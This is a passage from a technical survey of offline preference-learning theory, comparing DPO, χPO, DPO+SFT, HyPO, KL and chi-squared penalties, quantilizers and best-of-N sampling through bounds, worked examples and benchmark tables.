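| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 6.3% | 72.3% |
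| Good | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.004% | 0.2% |
| Bad | 0 | 1 | 5% | 93.7% | 25.9% |
| Poor | 0 | 0 | 40% | 0.03% | 1.6% |
| **Average true reward** | | | **0.30** | **0.03** | **0.36** |

DPO and χPO learn the same wrong reward, but DPO performs far worse than the reference policy, while χPO improves on it. This is because DPO multiplies the bad response's probability by almost 19, while χPO can multiply it by only about 5.

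In this example, DPO also lowers the probability of both responses in the data, including the safe one, which is usually preferred to the poor one. Several researchers had already observed the same effect on preferred and rejected responses. χPO makes the safe response more likely.

The comparison at β = 0.1 is unfair to DPO, because the same β is a weaker constraint in DPO than in χPO. At β = 0.5, DPO gives the bad response only 17% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.335, which is better than the reference policy and close to the best DPO can do here with any β. χPO does best at a β of roughly 0.14, where its average true reward is about 0.37. With ten comparisons and a well-chosen β for each method, χPO's advantage is only about 0.04.

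The theoretical claim is about how this difference changes as n grows. The one-prompt example does not establish it, because with a well-chosen β, DPO's shortfall relative to always giving the safe response still shrinks roughly as 1/√n. For a stronger result, Huang and colleagues add a second, equally common prompt, for which the safe response has a true reward of ln 2/(2 ln n), all other responses have a reward of zero, and the fitted reward is correct. DPO then exploits the error on the first prompt if β is small, but if β is large it leaves too much probability on zero-reward responses to the second, because the safe response's advantage is so slight.

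They prove that, with at least some fixed probability, DPO's shortfall in this construction is at least of order 1/ln n for every β. Adding a supervised term to DPO does not help. For χPO, setting β in proportion to 1/√n gives a shortfall of order 1/√n or less. Working out the best β for each method, again assuming that the learner picks the wrong reward, gives these shortfalls:

| Comparisons | DPO at its best β | χPO at its best β |
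|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.057 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0057 | 0.00003 |

DPO's shortfall only roughly halves as the number of comparisons, n, grows from 10,000 to a million. But the second prompt also becomes harder as n grows, because the safe response's advantage shrinks. If that advantage stayed fixed, the shortfall would fall as a power of n. The result shows that DPO has no good guarantee across all problems, which is weaker than showing that it learns slowly on any particular one.

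### The guarantee

The main theorem makes four assumptions:

- Annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and R, where R is at least 1.
- Both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, so μ = π_ref.
- The set Π of policies that the network can represent includes the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- For every policy in Π, the reward gap that χPO reads from any two responses to the same prompt is at most V.

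With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained policy π̂ then satisfies the following bound for every comparator π_c at once, up to constant factors:

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C(π_c)·L/n) + β·C(π_c) + V²·e^(4R)·L/(β·n),

where L = ln(|Π|/δ) and |Π| is the number of policies in Π.

The first term is the statistical error, which reflects how precisely n comparisons determine the comparator's reward. The second is the bias, the reward lost because the penalty restricts the policy. The third is the overoptimization error, the loss from exploiting mistakes in the fitted reward. Raising β increases the bias and reduces the overoptimization error. With the best β for a given comparator, the bias and overoptimization error are at most of the same order as the statistical error.

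The only coverage coefficient in the bound is the comparator's, so χPO needs single-policy coverage, while DPO needs all-policy coverage. The bound assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can achieve such a guarantee for arbitrary preferences.

### Why the penalty cancels the policy's own error

The proof treats χPO as if it had fitted a reward model and then optimized against it. The trained policy π̂ defines an implicit reward r̂ = β · φ(π̂/π_ref). Maximizing the χPO objective fits this reward to the comparisons, so differences in r̂ between responses from the reference policy are accurate, with root mean squared error ε. The trained policy is also the exact optimum for r̂ under the mixed penalty, because the formula that defines r̂ is the optimality condition.

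It follows that π̂ scores at least as high as π_c on the implicit reward minus the penalty. Its true shortfall is then at most the sum of two quantities:

1. the amount by which r̂ underestimates the comparator, plus the comparator's penalty;
2. the amount by which r̂ overestimates π̂, minus the penalty on π̂.

The error bound from the previous section limits the overestimate to ε·√C(π̂). The penalty subtracts at least (β/2)·(C(π̂) − 1). As the policy moves away from the data, its possible error grows with the square root of its coverage coefficient, but the penalty grows in proportion to the coefficient itself. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01:

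| C(π̂) | Largest overestimate | Chi-squared penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.995 | −0.995 |

The difference never exceeds ε²/(2β) + β/2, which is 0.13 here, so the guarantee does not depend on the learned policy's coverage, C(π̂). A KL penalty does not cancel C(π̂) in this way, because KL can stay small while C(π̂) becomes very large.

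The assumption about V limits every density ratio in Π to roughly V/β, so the data cover all the policies that χPO could choose. To the objection that this assumes the conclusion, Huang and colleagues reply that the limit excludes nothing that χPO needs, because the policy it aims for satisfies the limit anyway. The KL-regularized optimum can have density ratios near exp(R/β), so no comparable limit would work for DPO. Because of the cancellation, the shortfall in the theorem shrinks as n^(−1/2), whereas inserting the limit V/β into the general bound for all-policy coverage would give only n^(−1/3).

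### Constants and the choice of β

The theorem is much more informative about rates than about actual sample sizes. A more general version in the appendix states the constants. For the one-prompt example above, with two candidate policies, R = 1, V = 2, and a comparator that always gives the safe response, this version requires nearly a billion comparisons to guarantee a shortfall below 0.1 with 95% confidence, even with the best β. A real network has vastly more than two possible policies, which makes L much larger.

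The factor e^(2R) also makes the number of comparisons needed for a fixed shortfall grow as e^(4R), so raising R from 1 to 3 multiplies that number by almost 3,000 through this factor alone. The factor arises because large reward gaps are hard to estimate from comparisons. Annotators choose the better response 99.3% of the time when the gap is 5 and 99.8% when it is 6, and distinguishing these rates takes many labels. Huang and colleagues consider an exponential factor intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, and earlier guarantees also contain one.

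The best β depends on the comparator's coverage coefficient, which the developer does not know. Setting β in proportion to 1/√n without using the coefficient still gives a guarantee, but the number of comparisons needed then grows with C(π_c)² instead of C(π_c). In a setting where the policies come from a class of bounded reward functions, one value of β achieves the better rate for all comparators at once. However, the paper gives no way to find that value from data. A developer could try several values and have people judge the trained policies' responses, but methods for fixed datasets are meant to avoid collecting new labels.

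### Using a separate reward model

The KL term is unnecessary if developers fit an explicit reward model and then optimize the policy against it. Huang and colleagues also analyze this version, which replaces the density ratio w in the penalty with w/(1 + ηw), where η is a small positive number. This expression is close to w for moderate ratios but never exceeds 1/η.

The smoothing is needed because training estimates the average penalty from a finite set of prompts. If a policy has a very large density ratio on a few prompts outside that set, the estimate does not reflect it. Setting η = β/(8R) caps the penalty on one response at 8R, which still exceeds any possible reward.

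This version has a similar guarantee without the factor V, but its bound has extra terms for the limited number of prompts and for imperfect optimization. Adding unlabeled prompts reduces the first term, and they are usually much cheaper than human comparisons.

### The summarization experiment

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries. The reference policy was a version of Pythia-1B, an open language model, with supervised training on summaries. Training with χPO and DPO used about 93,000 comparisons. GPT-4o judged the trained models' summaries against those in the dataset on 512 prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, with standard errors over three random seeds.

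| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

DPO and χPO perform about equally well at DPO's usual setting, a β of 0.05 and one epoch (a single pass through the data). χPO does much better when training runs longer or β is smaller. In a two-epoch run, DPO peaked after about half an epoch and then declined, while χPO kept improving and then levelled off. χPO also stayed closer to the reference policy in KL divergence at the same β. The experiment supports the claim that χPO is more robust to poor settings than DPO, but does not show that χPO produces a better model when both methods are well tuned.

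Most of these runs replaced the chi-squared link with w^α + γ ln w, with additional clipping, because large density ratios sometimes made training unstable. Huang and colleagues searched over two values each of α and γ. A response's density ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so it can become very large. If training raises the probability of each token in a 200-token response by 5%, the response's ratio w is about 17,000, and the w term in the chi-squared link is roughly 1,800 times as large as ln w.

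Only the two-epoch run at β = 0.05 used α = 1, which is chi-squared. The other five settings used α = 1/4, which gives a divergence between KL and chi-squared. With α = 1/4, the density ratio is limited to about (1 + R/β)⁴. For R = 1 and β = 0.05, that limit is about 194,000, compared with 21 for chi-squared. The paper states that such link functions also have single-policy guarantees, with somewhat slower rates, but does not write out the proof. The search also tuned two parameters for χPO that DPO does not have.

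The experiment also violates the theorem's assumption that the reference policy generated the labelled responses, because the TL;DR comparisons date from 2020 and the Pythia models from 2023. Density ratios relative to Pythia therefore do not measure how well the data cover a policy.

### Later comparisons

*SquareχPO* (2025) extends χPO to handle preference labels that are corrupted or need privacy protection. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competing method, PEPO, which trains several DPO-style models on separate parts of the data and favors responses that all the models consider likely. PEPO therefore measures uncertainty by disagreement between models instead of distance from the reference policy.

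They trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset whose responses come from many language models, including GPT-4. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then compared each trained model's responses with its starting model's on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2. The win rates are for each method's best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with a supervised term |
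|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

χPO clearly improves on the starting models, so it works beyond the 1-billion-parameter scale of the original experiment. But each result comes from a single training run, and the reported errors of 1.2 to 1.6 points cover only the variation between instructions. The comparison also leaves out plain DPO, so it does not settle whether χPO is better than DPO at this scale. Selecting the best epoch hides any later decline, which is where χPO had its largest advantage on TL;DR.

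Barla and colleagues attribute PEPO's lead to the mismatch between the data and the reference policy, and they isolate this cause in a small simulation. The simulation has three actions with average rewards of 1, 1.5 and 1, and the data contain the best action 93% of the time. When the reference policy matches the data, χPO and PEPO both outperform DPO. When the reference policy instead gives the best action a probability of 0.00025 and one of the others a probability close to 1, χPO fails even though the data are unchanged.

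The limit on the density ratio explains the failure. To choose the best action every time, the policy would need a ratio of 4,000. At the β of 0.001 used in the simulation, a reward advantage of 0.5 allows a ratio of at most 501. Even with perfectly accurate average rewards, the mixed-penalty optimum would choose the best action only about 12% of the time. The penalty treats the action as uncertain because the reference policy rarely chooses it, although the data contain more information about it than about any other action. DPO also does badly in this simulation, but because the two inferior actions are rare in the data and their estimated rewards can easily be too high.

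PEPO's guarantee does not require knowing the data distribution or tuning β to the comparator's coverage. But it applies only to finite sets of prompts and responses, and the number of comparisons it needs grows with the number of prompts and the square of the number of responses. χPO's theorem covers general policy classes but requires the data to come from the reference policy. Barla and colleagues leave open whether a DPO-like method can achieve single-policy coverage for general policy classes when the data distribution is unknown.

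## When KL regularization does carry a guarantee

The case against KL so far concerns the true reward J(π) alone. KL does much better in a line of theory that judges a policy by its true reward minus the penalty:

J_β(π) = J(π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

This objective makes sense for a developer who values closeness to the reference policy for its own sake, perhaps because it keeps responses fluent and varied. The policy π_β that maximizes the objective is the exponential tilt of π_ref by the true reward divided by β.

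### Why the penalized goal is easier

The identity that gave the KL-regularized optimum also gives every policy's shortfall on the penalized goal:

J_β(π_β) − J_β(π) = β · KL(π‖π_β).

The KL between two nearby distributions grows with the square of the distance between them, so small mistakes do very little harm. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with true rewards of 0.5 and 0, and let β = 0.5. The optimum π_β gives the better response 73.1% of the time. The table shows what happens if the fitted reward understates this 0.5 gap.

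| Fitted gap | Probability of the better response | Loss in true reward | Loss in penalized objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 69.0% | 0.0205 | 0.0021 |
| 0.49 | 72.7% | 0.0020 | 0.00002 |

If the error is one tenth as large, the loss in true reward is also one tenth as large, but the loss on the penalized objective is only one hundredth as large. The trained policy loses some reward but also stays closer to the reference policy, and near the optimum the lower penalty almost offsets the lost reward.

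In general, if e is the fitted reward's error, the penalized shortfall equals the variance of e divided by 2β. The variance is taken under a policy between π_β and the trained policy π̂ that is optimal for some weighted average of the true and fitted rewards. Squared errors on the data shrink as 1/n, so the penalized shortfall can too, while a loss proportional to the error itself shrinks only as 1/√n. At the 1/n rate, reducing the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data instead of a hundred times.

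However, the data come from π_ref, and the formula depends on the error under a different policy. Most of the theorems below deal with this mismatch. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and, unless stated otherwise, data from the reference policy. The sample sizes below leave out constants, logarithmic factors and a factor for the size of the reward class.

### The first fast rates

Earlier analyses of KL-regularized RLHF ignored the penalty's statistical effect and gave sample sizes of order 1/ε² for a shortfall of ε. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, used the penalty's curvature to reach 1/(βε). They also proved that no method can do better in general than the smaller of 1/(βε) and 1/ε². The faster rate therefore improves on 1/ε² only when ε is smaller than β.

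They measure coverage through the reward class, using a coefficient D² that compares how much two candidate rewards can differ on any single response with how much they differ on average over the data. D² can be small even when density ratios are huge, because a response that never occurs in the data may share all its relevant features with responses that do. With a linear reward on d features, a well-chosen reference policy brings D² down to the order of d. But D² takes a maximum over all responses, so this is a form of all-policy coverage.

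Their method collects data in two stages:

1. Draw about D²/β² responses from the reference policy, have people rate them, and fit a reward. Its error on every response is then at most β.
2. Train a KL-regularized policy on this reward, draw about 1/(βε) responses from that policy, have people rate them too, and refit the reward on all the data.

Reward errors of at most β change each response's probability by only a constant factor, so the policy from the first stage covers the final one. With D² = 100, β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the first stage needs about 10,000 ratings and the second about 1,000. Drawing every response from the reference policy would take about D²/(βε), or 100,000 ratings. This reduction depends on labelling new responses partway through. The result also holds for pairwise comparisons, with an extra factor exponential in the range of the reward.

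The analysis also improves on Song and colleagues' guarantee for online RLHF, which requires the data to cover every policy within a KL ball. If C_ball is the largest density ratio in that ball, the required sample size falls from C_ball²/ε² to C_ball/(βε), but a large C_ball is still a problem.

### Adding pessimism

Under a KL penalty, overestimating a response's reward can do far more harm than underestimating it by the same amount. Suppose β = 0.05 in the one-in-a-million example and all responses are truly equally good, so that π_β is just π_ref. If the fitted reward is 1 too high on the rare response, the trained policy gives that response 99.8% of the time and loses 0.69 on the penalized objective, entirely from the KL penalty. If the fitted reward is 1 too low, the policy practically stops giving the response, but π_ref almost never gave it anyway, so the loss is only 0.00000005.

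*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses this asymmetry. Its method fits the reward by least squares, subtracts an uncertainty term that is larger where there is less data, and tilts the reference policy by the result. With high probability, the reduced reward never exceeds the true reward.

This removes the need for all-policy coverage. When all errors are underestimates, moving from π_β towards the trained policy shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest at the start of the path, under π_β itself, and the penalized shortfall is at most

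E[e²]/(2β), averaged over responses from π_β.

The data then have to cover only π_β, and the required sample size is of order 1/(βε) times a coverage coefficient for that policy. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order C* · min{1/(βε), 1/ε²}, where C* is the largest density ratio of π_β. Single-policy coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for the KL-penalized goal. However, the upper and lower bounds use different coefficients, which can differ by a factor as large as the number of prompts times the number of responses.

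The guarantee requires coverage of π_β, a policy the developer doesn't choose. Its density ratios can reach exp(1/β), so even single-policy coverage can be hard to satisfy when the penalty is weak.

Pessimism is unnecessary if the KL penalty is strong. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy on the path has a density ratio above exp(1/β), so the penalty in effect guarantees coverage of every policy the method could choose. The penalized shortfall is therefore at most exp(1/β) · MSE/(2β), whatever the signs of the errors. This bound loosens quickly as β falls, because exp(1/β) grows from 2.7 at β = 1 to about 22,000 at β = 0.1. A 2025 guarantee by Wu and colleagues for preference data also uses no pessimism and has the same exponential factor.

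### Divergences that need neither pessimism nor coverage

For chi-squared and similar penalties, Zhao and colleagues obtain the 1/(βε) rate without pessimism, and neither the upper nor the lower bound contains a coverage coefficient. The result holds when the penalty's function f, introduced above with χPO, is strongly convex, meaning that its second derivative never falls below some positive number. Half the chi-squared divergence meets this condition because f″(w) = 1 at every density ratio w, and so does the mixed penalty in χPO, for which f″(w) = 1 + 1/w. KL does not, because its f″(w) = 1/w approaches zero as the density ratio grows.

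For half the chi-squared divergence, let d be the difference between the trained policy's density ratio and the optimum's on each response.

1. The trained policy is the exact optimum for the fitted reward, so on the fitted objective it beats the true optimum by at least (β/2) · E_ref[d²]. This is the effect of the curvature.
2. Errors in the fitted reward can favor the trained policy by at most E_ref[d · e].
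3. The shortfall is therefore at most E_ref[d · e] − (β/2) · E_ref[d²]. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this never exceeds MSE/(2β).

The error in this bound is the ordinary mean squared error (MSE) on the reference policy's responses. In the one-in-a-million example, with an MSE of 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, the shortfall on the chi-squared objective is at most 0.00001, compared with 0.69 on the KL objective.

KL is also strongly convex with respect to the total variation distance between policies, so the same argument gives a bound of e_max²/(2β), where e_max is the largest error on any response. No amount of ordinary data can guarantee a small error on responses that never appear in it, unless the reward class links their rewards to those of responses that do.

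### What happens as the penalty weakens

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, worked out the dependence on β almost completely for finite problems, with S prompts, A responses and a separate reward for each pair. Their pessimistic method estimates each reward by the average rating and subtracts a term proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of ratings for that pair. Write M for S · A · C*. The penalized shortfall is then of order

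- M/(βn) when β is above roughly √(M/n), and
- √(M/n) when β is below that threshold.

They prove matching lower bounds in both ranges, up to logarithms. For M = 1,000, the formulas give:

| Ratings | Threshold for β | Shortfall at β = 0.1 | Shortfall at β = 0.01 | Shortfall as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 100 million | 0.0032 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |

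A penalty coefficient of 0.01 has no statistical benefit with a million ratings, but it reduces the shortfall by a factor of three with 100 million.

The lower bounds use different hard cases for strong and weak penalties. Under a strong penalty, the optimal policy spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner has to estimate all their rewards well. Under a weak penalty, the hard cases have several responses tied for best. An unpenalized learner could settle on any one of them, but even a vanishing KL penalty makes the optimal policy divide its probability among them in proportion to the reference policy. This keeps C* small even though the learner still has to tell many responses apart.

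### Forward KL and longer episodes

*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/ε rate to the forward divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), again using pessimism. The best earlier bound was of order 1/ε². For finite problems, the paper's upper bound is S · A · C*²/(βε), where C* now refers to the forward-KL optimum. Its lower bound, S · A/(βε), does not include C*, so it does not show that coverage is necessary here. The paper also shows that the slow rate returns when the penalty is weak.

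This result is not a reason to use forward KL as a safeguard on its own. The forward-KL optimum has the density ratio β/(λ − r(x, y)), where λ is a constant for each prompt, slightly larger than the highest reward. If one very rare response has a fitted reward of 1 and all others have 0, the optimal policy gives that response a probability of about 1 − β for any β below 1, however rare it is. With β = 0.1 and a reference probability of one in a million, that probability is 90%, compared with 2.2% under the usual reverse KL. Forward KL stays finite even when the policy moves probability to responses outside the reference policy's support, so Zhao and colleagues have to assume that every response has positive reference probability.

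The theorems so far treat a whole response as one action. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, 2026) studies episodes of H steps. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates the estimates one observed step at a time. Without pessimism, Q-learning reaches the 1/ε rate, but the sample size contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), which is about 10¹³ for five steps and β = 1. Adding pessimism by subtracting an uncertainty term removes this factor and leaves a sample size of order H⁷ · S · A · C*/(βε), where S now counts states and C* compares occupancy measures.

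Hao and colleagues also allow the data to come from a policy other than π_ref. The data must then include every action that the reference policy might take in the states the optimal policy visits, because the KL-regularized optimum gives every such action a nonzero probability.

### DPO with a supervised term

The methods above need an explicit measure of uncertainty. In 2024, Liu et al., Cen et al., and Fisch et al. all proposed a simpler method, which Huang et al. call DPO+SFT. It adds α · β · E_ref[ln π(y|x)] to the DPO objective, where α is a positive weight. This term is the usual supervised fine-tuning objective, and it favors policies that keep the reference policy's responses likely.

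The supervised term acts as a form of pessimism. In DPO, each policy π corresponds to the reward that makes it optimal. Under that reward, π scores higher than the reference policy on the penalized objective by β · KL(π_ref‖π), which equals a constant minus β · E_ref[ln π(y|x)]. Among rewards that fit the comparisons equally well, the supervised term therefore favors the one whose optimal policy improves least on the reference policy.

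The existing single-policy guarantees for DPO+SFT assume convexity, meaning that whenever the class contains two policies (or, in some versions, two reward functions), it also contains their weighted averages. The four-response example from the discussion of χPO shows what can go wrong without this assumption. In that example, the true reward and one that swaps the good and bad responses fit the data equally well. The reference policy gives these two responses the same probability, so the predicted improvement is exactly the same under both rewards. The supervised term doesn't separate the rewards either, so the learner may still choose the wrong one.

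The class can also include the average of the two rewards, which scores the safe, good and bad responses at 0.5 each. This average fits the data just as well and predicts less improvement, so the supervised term favors it. At β = 0.1, the resulting policy gives the safe response 83% of the time and has an average true reward of 0.50, compared with 0.03 for DPO with the wrong reward.

Huang and colleagues prove that DPO+SFT has no single-policy guarantee without convexity, which they consider an unrealistic assumption for language models. Averaging two of DPO's implicit rewards corresponds to taking a geometric mean of two networks' probabilities for whole responses, which a network of the same design generally cannot reproduce. They find the failure surprising because an online method that subtracts the supervised term to encourage exploration has guarantees without such a condition.

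The supervised term also has the same weakness as forward KL. A policy that gives 5% of its probability to a bad response and scales down all others proportionally increases the forward KL by only about 0.05, no matter how rare the bad response was before.

### HyPO

Song and colleagues instead control reverse KL with hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), the modified version of DPO whose summarization results appear above. HyPO estimates KL from fresh responses, which need no labels or reward model.

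HyPO is based on a limit on the KL of policies trained with online RLHF. If DPO could first discard every policy beyond that limit, it would have the same guarantee as online RLHF. This filtering isn't possible with neural networks, so HyPO replaces the limit with a KL penalty whose weight the developer tunes.

Besides summarization, they tested it on general conversation, training only the last four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations out of 10, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rates are corrected for response length.

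| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.0% | 8.10 |
| DPO | 28.4% | 7.75 |
| HyPO | 30.7% | 8.09 |

HyPO improves on DPO in both columns, but on MT-Bench it only avoids the decline that DPO causes. Over five epochs of training on summarization, HyPO also drifted less from the reference policy than DPO did. Its win rates there remained below those of PPO, a standard online method with a separate reward model. These results support estimating KL on the policy's own responses. They provide little evidence about whether KL is the right divergence, because they include no comparison with a version of HyPO that penalizes chi-squared on the same fresh samples.

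### How much of the charge survives

For a developer who cares only about true reward, the penalty counts as a cost. Any comparator π_c satisfies

J(π_c) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π_β) − J_β(π̂)] + β · KL(π_c‖π_ref).

To bring the right-hand side down to ε, β generally has to shrink in proportion to ε, and the fast rate of 1/(βε) becomes 1/ε² again. The choice of divergence then matters a great deal. Suppose the comparator has a density ratio of 148 on every response it uses, so that its KL is 5 and its coverage coefficient is 148. The developer wants a true reward within 0.1 of the comparator's and allows half of that for the penalty. The bounds in this section then require the following accuracy on the reference policy's responses:

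| Method | β | Largest permissible mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Half chi-squared penalty | 0.0007 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| KL penalty, with a reward that never overestimates | 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

At β = 0.01, a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and a fitted reward 1 above all others would take over 99.9% of the policy's output, so the first figure is not just the result of a loose bound. The last row uses the standard argument for pessimism. If the fitted reward never exceeds the true one, the trained policy falls short of the comparator by at most the average underestimate on the comparator's own responses, plus the comparator's KL penalty. The KL term only increases this bound, and the argument also holds with β = 0.

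KL-penalized objectives are therefore not inherently hard to learn, and they are easier to learn than plain reward when the penalty is fixed and fairly strong. But a KL penalty still does not supply pessimism by itself when β is small. Combining it with a pessimistic reward solves this in theory, but the uncertainty term is hard to compute for language models. Ji and colleagues count ratings per response, which is useless when almost every response is unique. Huang and colleagues argue that the more general uncertainty terms in the literature cannot be implemented faithfully at this scale. A chi-squared penalty needs only the density ratio, which can be computed from the policy and the reference model.

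## Capping the density ratio through sampling

A chi-squared penalty limits the average density ratio. A stricter constraint caps the ratio on every response, so that none can be more than, say, 100 times as likely as under the reference policy. Developers can impose such a cap without training by drawing several responses from the reference policy and choosing among them.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a cap of this kind in a 2016 workshop paper. Her quantilizer ranks possible actions by estimated utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a base distribution made up of actions a human might take, weighted by their likelihood. For a language model, the actions are responses, the fitted reward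 is the utility, and π_ref is the base distribution.

Let h(y) ≥ 0 be some harm that the fitted reward overlooks, and let Q be the quantilizer's distribution. The guarantee has a two-line proof:

1. Q(y) ≤ π_ref(y)/q for every response, because the quantilizer multiplies reference probabilities in the top fraction by 1/q and sets the rest to zero.
2. Multiplying both sides by h(y) and summing over responses gives E_Q[h] ≤ E_ref[h]/q.

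Choosing from the top 10% therefore multiplies expected harm by at most 10, and choosing from the top 1% by at most 100. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in a million responses, a 1% quantilizer causes one at most once in 10,000 responses.

No looser constraint gives the same guarantee, because if a policy made some response more than 1/q times as likely, a harm that occurs only on that response would exceed the limit. Among policies within the cap, the quantilizer has the highest average fitted reward because it gives the best-scoring responses as much probability as the cap allows.

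A 1% quantilizer has a density ratio of 100 on every response it uses, so its coverage coefficient is 100 and its KL divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6. Other policies with the same coverage coefficient or KL can be much riskier. For the bad response with a reference probability of one in a million, the largest possible shares are:

| Constraint | Largest share of the bad response |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% |
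| Coverage coefficient of at most 100 | 1% |
| Density ratio of at most 100 | 0.01% |

### What the base distribution has to provide

The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy rarely gives harmful responses. If it gives them 2% of the time, the limit for a 1% quantilizer is 100 times that, or 200%, which rules nothing out.

The proof also requires that h is never negative, so that hidden benefits in some responses cannot offset hidden harms in others. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops this condition. In that paper's model, true performance is the sum of an explicit reward and an implicit reward that the designer failed to write down. The base distribution consists of human demonstrations, whose average implicit reward is at least −k. If implicit reward never exceeds zero, a quantilizer's average implicit reward is at least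 −k/q. If implicit reward can reach b, the guarantee weakens to −k/q − (1 − q)b/q. With k = 0.01 and q = 0.1, raising b from 0 to 1 lowers the guaranteed value from −0.1 to −9.1. If implicit reward has no upper limit, the best guarantee comes from either pure imitation or pure optimization, so quantilizing has no advantage. MIRI mentions a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

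The caps multiply when choices are repeated. Ten separate choices from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely. In a language model, a cap of 2 on each token would allow a 200-token response to become 2²⁰⁰ (about 10⁶⁰) times as likely, so the cap needs to apply to whole responses.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks, each with a proxy reward that differed from true performance. In one, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, while its true score came from moving forward and staying upright. In all three tasks, reinforcement learning on the proxy scored high on the proxy but low on true performance, and the quantilizers had better true performance. Compared with plain imitation of the demonstrations, a 1% quantilizer did clearly better on the robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theory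 gave a guarantee for only one of the three tasks, a pinball game, which was one of the two where imitation did better. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy the top demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. It can return a response only if that response is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N · π_ref(y|x). The density ratio is therefore at most N.

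If rewards are continuous, so that ties never occur, a short calculation gives the other two measures. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. Under the reference policy, u is uniform between 0 and 1.

1. The winner's rank is below u only if all N draws rank below u, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives a density of N · u^(N−1). The reference density is 1, so this is also the density ratio.
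2. The KL divergence is the winner's average of ln(N · u^(N−1)), or ln N + (N − 1) · E[ln u]. Under the winner's distribution E[ln u] = −1/N, so the KL is ln N − (N − 1)/N.
3. The coverage coefficient is the reference average of the squared ratio. Integrating N² · u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1 gives N²/(2N − 1).

| N | Maximum density ratio | KL divergence | Coverage coefficient | Winner's average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
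| 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 5.3 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.62 | 50.3 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.91 | 500.3 | 0.999 |

The coverage coefficient is about N/2, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 2/N. When individual responses have substantial probability, these formulas give only upper limits. For example, if a model is equally likely to answer yes or no to a question, the KL never exceeds ln 2, however large N is.

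Best-of-N is safer than its KL alone guarantees. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the base policy, best-of-N with N = 1,000 returns it at most 0.1% of the time, while another policy with the same KL of 5.9 nats could return it 48% of the time.

### Why large N still overoptimizes

The cap rises in proportion to N. If the fitted reward ranks the one-in-a-million response highest, best-of-N returns it whenever it is drawn. The chance of drawing it is 9.5% for N = 100,000, 63% for N = 1 million and over 99.99% for N = 10 million.

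Common errors can cause trouble at much smaller N. Under the chi-squared bound, the fitted reward can overstate the average quality of best-of-N's responses by up to about √(N/2) times its root mean squared error on reference responses. From N = 100 to N = 1,000, this limit more than triples, while the winner's average rank rises only from 0.990 to 0.999. Past some N, drawing more responses may therefore select more for errors in the fitted reward than for better responses.

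### A limit for every sampling method

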